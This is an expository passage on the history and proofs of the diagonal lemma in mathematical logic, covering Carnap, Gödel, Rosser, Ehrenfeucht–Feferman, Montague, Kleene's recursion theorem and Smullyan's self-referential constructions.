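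### Carnap's explanation and his exchange with Gödel

The American philosopher C. H. Langford asked Carnap about vicious regress, and Carnap explained in a letter of 26 August 1935 why he thought such sentences harmless. He wrote that a regress arises when a symbol occurs in its own definition, as when someone defines A₄ as "A₄ is not provable". A purely formal rule of his languages forbids such definitions, so nobody needs to consider a sentence's meaning to rule them out.

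G obeys the rule because its definition mentions the code of a formula with a free variable and a substitution into that formula, but not G itself. Analysing the definition shows first that G has a certain form and states that sentences of a certain form are unprovable, and then that the two forms are the same. Gödel makes much the same point in a footnote to his 1931 paper.

In the foreword to his book, Carnap thanks Gödel for reading a draft in 1932 and suggesting improvements. On 14 September of that year, Carnap noted in his diaries (*Tagebücher*) a letter from Gödel objecting that the definition of "analytic" was wrong. Neither the foreword nor the diary entry connects Gödel's suggestions with section 35, so they do not show whether he contributed to the generalisation.

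### Gödel's acknowledgment and the undefinability of truth

In 1934 Gödel lectured on his results at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser took notes. According to Smith, section 7 of the notes states the semantic form of the lemma, that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D that is true if and only if A(⌜D⌝) is true, and Gödel credits this to Carnap in footnote 23.

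Gödel used it to show that no formula of the language expresses truth. Suppose Tr(x) did. Then for every sentence C, the equivalence C ↔ Tr(⌜C⌝) would be true. Applying Carnap's result to ¬Tr(x) gives a sentence D such that

D ↔ ¬Tr(⌜D⌝) is true.

But D ↔ Tr(⌜D⌝) would also be true, since Tr(x) expresses truth. Tr(⌜D⌝) would then be true exactly when it is not, so no such formula exists.

Unlike truth, provability can be expressed by a formula, so the provable sentences cannot be the same as the true ones. If every provable sentence is true, then some true sentence is unprovable, and its negation, being false, is unprovable too. This establishes incompleteness without finding a particular undecidable sentence. Gödel later described the undefinability of truth as "the true reason for the existence of undecidable propositions".

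Alfred Tarski had already published the theorem that truth is undefinable. He wrote his monograph on truth in 1931 and added the proof, which drew on Gödel's paper, while the Polish edition of 1933 was going to press. He considered the property that n has when φₙ(n̄) is not true, supposed that some φₖ(x) expressed it, and took n to be k, without starting from a general fixed-point result. According to John Dawson, whom Smith cites, Gödel's correspondence with Paul Bernays shows that Gödel knew of the undefinability of truth in 1931, although his paper does not mention it. Carnap's observation is closely related to Tarski's theorem, since Salehi proves that the semantic form of the diagonal lemma is equivalent to the theorem.

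Footnote 23 shows that Gödel credited Carnap, but not that he had done so by 1934, because the footnote may not have been in the original notes. Carnap's book came out in the same year as the lectures, but Gödel had read the draft, so he could have cited the result from the start. The reference could also have been added in a revision. Smith mentions corrections that Gödel made before approving the notes and a further corrected version printed in 1965, and Salehi cites a later reprint "with corrections and modifications". Princeton University's *Contents and Arrangement*, part of a guide to Gödel's papers, lists a microfilm of the 1934 lectures at the Institute, which could be compared with the printed text.

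In his 1934 lectures, Gödel also came very close to showing that the formal system proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). The system has an operator for "the least number such that", which supplies a term for sub. In Smith's reconstruction, the incompleteness proof uses the fact that the system proves sub(p̄, p̄) = ⌜G⌝, and the equivalence follows in one more line. Smith finds it "a little odd" that Gödel did not write that line.

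### Did Carnap prove the lemma?

Smith maintains that Carnap stated only the semantic form, and in July 2012 he asked the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list who first stated the syntactic one. Harry Deutsch (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, asked in reply whether the completeness theorem doesn't supply the rest. That theorem, also Gödel's, says that a first-order theory, which quantifies over objects but not over properties, proves every sentence that is true in all its models, the interpretations that make its axioms true.

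Three days later Deutsch withdrew the suggestion as a misunderstanding, but returned to it the same afternoon after noticing that the textbook by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey uses the completeness theorem to prove the lemma. In a last message, Deutsch concluded that Carnap had proved the lemma "as we know it" and had perhaps omitted the appeal to completeness, which Gödel probably took for granted.

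The reply fails because Section 35 shows that D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) is true in one model, the natural numbers, while the completeness theorem requires truth in every model of T. If truth in the natural numbers were enough, T would prove every true sentence of arithmetic, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

The faulty formula Sub(x, y, z) ∨ z = Sz, from the discussion of uniqueness, is an example. It expresses sub, so the proof of the semantic form works with it, but the equivalence it yields for the property x = Sx fails in the model where Caesar is his own successor.

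To exclude such models, T must prove that ⌜D⌝ is the only value of sub(k, k), that is, it must represent sub and not merely express it. A textbook can then check the equivalence in an arbitrary model and invoke the completeness theorem, as Deutsch noticed. But the proof depends on representability, and the equivalence can be derived directly from that without the completeness theorem. The completeness theorem also does not apply to Language II under its intended interpretation, because Language II has variables for properties and for properties of properties and so is not first-order.

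Carnap has a better defence in his own section 36, where he holds that Language II proves every true definite sentence. The equation sub(k̄, k̄) = ⌜D⌝ is definite and true, so II proves it, and by substituting equals II proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). Carnap thus had the premises of the syntactic form for Language II, and Smith agrees that the missing step is very small. But Carnap did not take that step in section 35, and his incompleteness argument in section 36 does not cite the general equivalence as a theorem of II.

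### What the syntactic form adds

A short argument shows how much can depend on the missing step. Suppose some formula Pr(x) represented provability in a consistent T, so that T proved Pr(⌜C⌝) for every sentence C that it proves and refuted Pr(⌜C⌝) for every other sentence. By the syntactic form there is a D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ ¬Pr(⌜D⌝).

If T proves D, it proves ¬Pr(⌜D⌝) by the equivalence and Pr(⌜D⌝) by representation, so T is inconsistent. If T does not prove D, it proves ¬Pr(⌜D⌝) by representation and therefore D by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if T is consistent, no formula represents provability in T.

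With only the semantic form, the second case leads to no contradiction. T proves ¬Pr(⌜D⌝), and if everything T proves is true, D is true too. But the semantic form does not let us derive D from ¬Pr(⌜D⌝) within T, so D could be a true sentence that T does not prove.

The formula Prov(x) still expresses provability, and T proves Prov(⌜C⌝) whenever it proves C, because it can verify any particular proof. But Prov(x) does not represent provability in T, because for some sentences C that T does not prove, T also does not refute Prov(⌜C⌝). G is one such sentence, since if T proved ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), it would also prove G. Since Q represents every property that a machine can decide, no machine can decide which sentences T proves.

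Smith uses this result to interpret the rest of Carnap's book. When Carnap returns to incompleteness in section 60, he calls provability "definable" in arithmetic. This is true if "definable" means that a formula expresses provability, but false if it means that a formula represents it, so Smith infers that Carnap was still using the semantic notion.

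## Who first stated the modern lemma, and how did later logicians recast it?

If Carnap stated only the semantic form, someone else first stated that T itself proves the equivalence. The usual candidate is J. Barkley Rosser, but two careful readers of his 1939 paper disagree about which form he stated. In the early 1960s other logicians extended the lemma to formulas with free variables, and Raymond Smullyan replaced substitution with simpler operations.

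### Smoryński's chronology

Smoryński (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, traced the lemma through what he called "a cursory examination of the more important papers". In the notation used here, his chronology is:

- 1931, Gödel: there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ ¬Prov(⌜D⌝).
- 1939, Rosser: for every formula A(x) with only x free, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).
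- 1960, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Solomon Feferman: for every formula A(y, x) with only y and x free, there is a formula F(x) such that, for every number n, T ⊢ F(n̄) ↔ A(⌜F(n̄)⌝, n̄).
- 1962, Richard Montague: for every such A(y, x), there is a formula F(x) such that T ⊢ F(x) ↔ A(⌜F(x)⌝, x).

Carnap is not on the list. The first entry also goes beyond Gödel's text, since Gödel did not write out that equivalence when he constructed his sentence. Smoryński seems to be recording in modern notation what each construction establishes, rather than what each author wrote.

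### Rosser in 1936 and 1939

Rosser had already used a fixed point of a second property in 1936. Gödel needed ω-consistency to show that T does not refute G, and Rosser wanted to assume only that T is consistent. Let RProv(y) mean "some number codes a proof of the formula with code y, and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation". In Smith's reconstruction, Rosser's sentence R satisfies

T ⊢ R ↔ ¬RProv(⌜R⌝).

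Suppose T proves R, and let m be the code of the proof. Since T is consistent, no number codes a proof of ¬R. T proves this for each number below m, so it proves RProv(⌜R⌝). By the equivalence, T then also proves ¬R, which contradicts its consistency.

Now suppose T proves ¬R, and let m be the code of that proof. T proves that no number up to m codes a proof of R. Any proof of R with a larger code would be preceded by the refutation coded by m. So T proves ¬RProv(⌜R⌝), and by the equivalence it proves R, again a contradiction. Both halves of the argument require the equivalence to be provable in T, not merely true. Smith adds that Rosser did not fully spell out the proof in 1936.

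Three years later, Rosser (1939) gave the general statement in *An informal exposition of proofs of Gödel's theorems and Church's theorem*, a paper meant to explain the results "as non-technically as possible". He added "for suitable L" to his theorems, where L is the formal logic, to cover assumptions that nobody had yet written down in a form the average reader could follow.

The dispute is about Rosser's Lemma 1. In Smith's paraphrase, if a formula expresses a property, then some formula, with number n, is true just when n has the property. This is Carnap's semantic form. The proof Smith describes fits this form because it requires only that a formula express sub, not that T represent sub. In his chronology, Smoryński credits Rosser with the provable equivalence.

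Smith's reading is better supported. He describes the lemma, its proof and its role in the paper, whereas Smoryński gives one line of symbols in a list that also credits Gödel with an equivalence Gödel did not write down. But Smith's evidence is not decisive, because he deliberately restates every author's work in his own uniform terminology. He uses "express" only for truth, while some older authors used it for what T can prove. Smith remarks that Rosser attaches no importance to this distinction, so Rosser's lemma may be less definite than either reading implies.

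Rosser's use of the lemma may explain the disagreement. He used it to introduce a proof of Gödel's theorem that, in Smith's summary, passes from T ⊢ ¬G to T ⊢ Prov(⌜G⌝). This step requires T to prove the equivalence. Smith calls the move from a lemma about truth to an argument about provability "an unfortunate presentational lapse". A reader who looks at how Rosser uses the lemma could easily credit him with the syntactic form, even if he stated only the semantic one.

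If Smith is right, the earliest statement of the syntactic form in Smoryński's chronology dates from 1960. The sentence version is a special case of the Ehrenfeucht–Feferman version. Given a formula A(y), applying their result to A(y) ∧ x = x yields a formula F(x). If D is F(0), then T proves D ↔ (A(⌜D⌝) ∧ 0 = 0), and hence D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). Since Smoryński did not search exhaustively, someone may have stated the lemma in print between 1939 and 1960.

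### Formulas with free variables

The sentence version already gives a fixed point of A(y, n̄) for each number n, but these sentences could be unrelated. Ehrenfeucht and Feferman give a single formula F(x) whose instances F(0), F(S0), F(SS0) and so on are all fixed points.

A theorem John Shepherdson published in 1960 shows why this is useful. Let T contain Peano arithmetic, and let X and Y be disjoint sets of numbers, each of which a machine can list. Then some formula F(x) is true of exactly the members of X, and T proves F(n̄) exactly when n is in X and refutes it exactly when n is in Y.

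To prove this, imagine a search through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on for two kinds of evidence. Evidence of the first kind is a refutation of F(n̄) or a verification that n is in X. Evidence of the second kind is a proof of F(n̄) or a verification that n is in Y. The Ehrenfeucht–Feferman version yields a formula F(x) such that, for every n, T proves

F(n̄) ↔ evidence of the first kind turns up, and none of the second kind turns up before it.

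Suppose n is in X. Then the search succeeds after finitely many steps, and T can verify the outcome. If evidence of the second kind came first, it would be a proof of F(n̄), because n is not in Y. But T would then prove that the second kind came first, and so refute F(n̄), which is impossible if T is consistent. So evidence of the first kind comes first, F(n̄) is true, and T proves it. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that T refutes F(n̄) when n is in Y.

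If n is in neither set, the only possible evidence is a proof or a refutation of F(n̄). A proof would be evidence of the second kind with no competing evidence, so T would also refute F(n̄). Likewise, a refutation would lead to a proof. T therefore neither proves nor refutes F(n̄). Since no evidence of the first kind exists, F(n̄) is false, as the theorem requires.

Montague's version differs from the 1960 version in two ways. First, the code ⌜F(n̄)⌝ in the 1960 version changes with n, whereas Montague's ⌜F(x)⌝ is one fixed number, the code of the formula with its variable still in place. Second, T proves Montague's equivalence with x free, and so for all x at once, which is stronger than proving each instance separately. Smoryński says that Ehrenfeucht and Feferman's argument also establishes a general equivalence, but they state only its instances.

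A small change to the standard construction gives Montague's result. Suppose T's language has a term s(z) for the function that takes the code m of a formula, replaces the variable z in that formula with the numeral for m, leaves x unchanged, and returns the code of the result.

1. Let B(z, x) be A(s(z), x), and let k be its code.
2. Let F(x) be B(k̄, x), which is A(s(k̄), x).
3. By the definition of s, the value of s(k) is the code of F(x), so T ⊢ s(k̄) = ⌜F(x)⌝.
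4. Substituting equals gives T ⊢ F(x) ↔ A(⌜F(x)⌝, x).

The 1960 version follows from this one if we apply Montague's theorem to A(sub(y, x), x) instead of A(y, x). The value of sub(⌜F(x)⌝, n) is ⌜F(n̄)⌝, so T proves F(n̄) ↔ A(⌜F(n̄)⌝, n̄) for every n.

Smoryński judged that the two weaker versions are enough for a great many applications. He wrote that uses of Montague's theorem "tend to yield expected results", and called a lemma of Daniel Leivant's "a very nice exception". *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) describes the version for sentences as the simplest and the most often used.

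### Kleene's recursion theorem

Montague's theorem has the same form as one that Stephen Kleene proved about programs in 1938. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every computable function g(e, x) there is a program e that, given the input x, outputs g(e, x). A program can therefore use its own code in its calculations. To construct e, let s(m, n) be the code of the program that runs program m with n as its first input. Let k be a program that, given m and x, outputs g(s(m, m), x), and let e be s(k, k). Given x, program e runs k on the inputs k and x, so it outputs g(s(k, k), x), which is g(e, x). Fixing an input here corresponds to inserting a numeral in arithmetic. However, Kleene's theorem is about what programs output and does not involve provability in a theory.

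### Why textbooks left the lemma out

Nearly twenty years after Montague's paper, many textbooks still did not include the diagonal lemma. Smoryński named five basic ones, including those by Kleene, Elliott Mendelson and Joseph Shoenfield. Most others, such as the books by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey and by Herbert Enderton, gave it only in "its most rudimentary form". The two expositions of incompleteness that Smoryński considered most substantial, by Andrzej Mostowski and Wolfgang Stegmüller, did not state the lemma explicitly in any form. The full theorem had only recently appeared in a book, a more advanced one by Boolos.

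Smoryński thought the reasons were "sociological rather than mathematical". His "pet theory" was that logicians were diffident about philosophical issues. He also blamed the success of the theory of computable functions, which, under Kleene's influence, drew attention away from the linguistic side of Gödel's work. Computability theory gave an easy way to prove the basic incompleteness results, using sets whose members a machine can list but whose membership it cannot decide. Many researchers concluded that nothing important remained to be done.

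Shepherdson's theorem is one of Smoryński's counterexamples. Ehrenfeucht and Feferman used methods from computability theory to obtain a formula that T proves for exactly the members of X. Hilary Putnam and Smullyan obtained one that T also refutes for exactly the members of Y. Marie Hájková and Petr Hájek then made the formula true of exactly the members of X as well, but needed a more complicated formula. Smoryński eventually recovered the whole result by computability methods, using two pairs of specially chosen sets, whereas the fixed point gives it directly.

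Salehi gives a less sociological explanation, that the standard proof is "so tricky and hard to relate" that many authors tried to avoid the lemma. Both accounts could be true, since an author who found the proof unsatisfying could use computability theory instead. Smoryński's later history, *The Early History of Formal Diagonalization* (2023), also includes proofs that avoid diagonalisation.

### Smullyan's norms

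In a 1957 paper, *Languages in Which Self Reference Is Possible*, Smullyan constructed self-referential sentences using an operation he called the norm, which attaches an expression to its own name. This method doesn't require substituting anything for a variable.

The simplest illustration is a puzzle about a printing machine, which Smullyan used to introduce Gödel's theorem and which *gödel's incompleteness illustrated* (2017) retells. The machine prints strings of the five symbols ~, P, N, ( and ). The norm of an expression X is X(X), so the norm of P~ is P~(P~). Four kinds of string count as sentences, and they have these meanings:

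- P(X): the machine can print X.
- ~P(X): the machine cannot print X.
- PN(X): the machine can print the norm of X.
- ~PN(X): the machine cannot print the norm of X.

Assume that the machine prints only true sentences. Is there a true sentence that it cannot print?

The sentence ~PN(~PN) means that the machine cannot print the norm of ~PN. That norm is ~PN(~PN) itself, so the sentence is true if and only if the machine cannot print it. If the machine could print it, it would be false, but the machine prints no false sentences. The machine therefore cannot print it, and it is true. The machine cannot print PN(~PN) either, since that is false.

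The sentence PN(PN), by contrast, is true if the machine can print it and false if the machine cannot, and the rules allow either case.

P corresponds to provability in the standard proof, and N to the function sub(x, x). The expression ~PN corresponds to the formula B(x), and ~PN(~PN) to the sentence D. The puzzle uses only the semantic form of the lemma, because it concerns what is true and involves no theory that proves the equivalence.

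The same idea works with numbers. In one of Smullyan's systems, a predicate followed by a numeral is a sentence, so he could take the norm of an expression to be the expression followed by the numeral for its own code. His coding makes the norm easy to calculate, because if an expression has code x, its norm has code x × 10ˣ. At W. V. Quine's suggestion, Smullyan remarked that the norm of a predicate means in effect that the predicate is autological, the opposite of Grelling's "heterological".

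To see how a coding can achieve this, let the numeral for n be a string of n strokes. Give each symbol a digit from 1 to 9, with 9 for the stroke, and let the code of an expression be one more than the number its digits form. A symbol with digit 3 then has code 4. Its norm is the symbol followed by four strokes. The norm's digits are 39999, so its code is 40,000, or 4 × 10⁴.

### Concatenation instead of substitution

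In the ordinary language of arithmetic, a formula followed by a numeral is not a sentence. Smullyan's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (1992) therefore uses a different way of applying a formula E(x) to a number n:

∀x(x = n̄ → E(x)).

This means "every number equal to n satisfies E", which is logically equivalent to E(n̄). But writing E(n̄) requires replacing every free occurrence of x in E(x) with the numeral, while leaving alone any occurrence that a quantifier in the formula already binds. Smullyan's sentence keeps E(x) unchanged and consists of "∀x(x =", the numeral, an arrow, E(x) and a closing parenthesis. The new quantifier binds exactly those occurrences of x that were free in E(x).

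Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results when E(x) is the formula with code n. We can then prove the diagonal lemma as follows.

1. Let B(x) be a formula for "d(x) has the property A", and let k be its code.
2. Let D be ∀x(x = k̄ → B(x)).
3. By the definition of d, the value of d(k) is the code of D.
4. D is logically equivalent to B(k̄), which means that d(k) has the property A.
5. If B(x) expresses "d(x) has the property A", then D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) is true. If T also represents d, and B(x) uses the representing formula, then T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

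Joining strings corresponds to a simple calculation on their codes. In Heck's base-16 coding, if X has code a, and Y has code b and ℓ symbols, then XY has code a × 16^ℓ + b. For example, "0=" has code 191 and "0" has code 11, so 0=0 has code 191 × 16 + 11 = 3067, as before. Expressing d in arithmetic therefore requires formulas for exponentiation and for joining strings, but no formula for substituting a numeral for a variable.

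### A common construction

In *Fixed points and self-reference* (1984), Smullyan derived Gödel's diagonal argument and a generalisation of the recursion theorem from one abstract fixed-point theorem that does not presuppose formal theories or computability. His book *Diagonalization and Self-Reference* (1994) extends this approach to fixed points in the study of formal theories, in computability theory and in combinatory logic, a theory of functions in which any expression can take any expression, including itself, as its argument.

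Combinatory logic shows the shared pattern with the least apparatus. Write FX for F applied to X. For every expression A there is an expression B such that, for all F,

BF = A(FF).

Taking F to be B gives BB = A(BB), so BB is a fixed point of A. In arithmetic, a formula cannot apply directly to itself, so it applies to its own code, and provable equivalence replaces "=". The condition on B then becomes the one Serény modelled on "heterological", and taking F to be B again gives the diagonal lemma.
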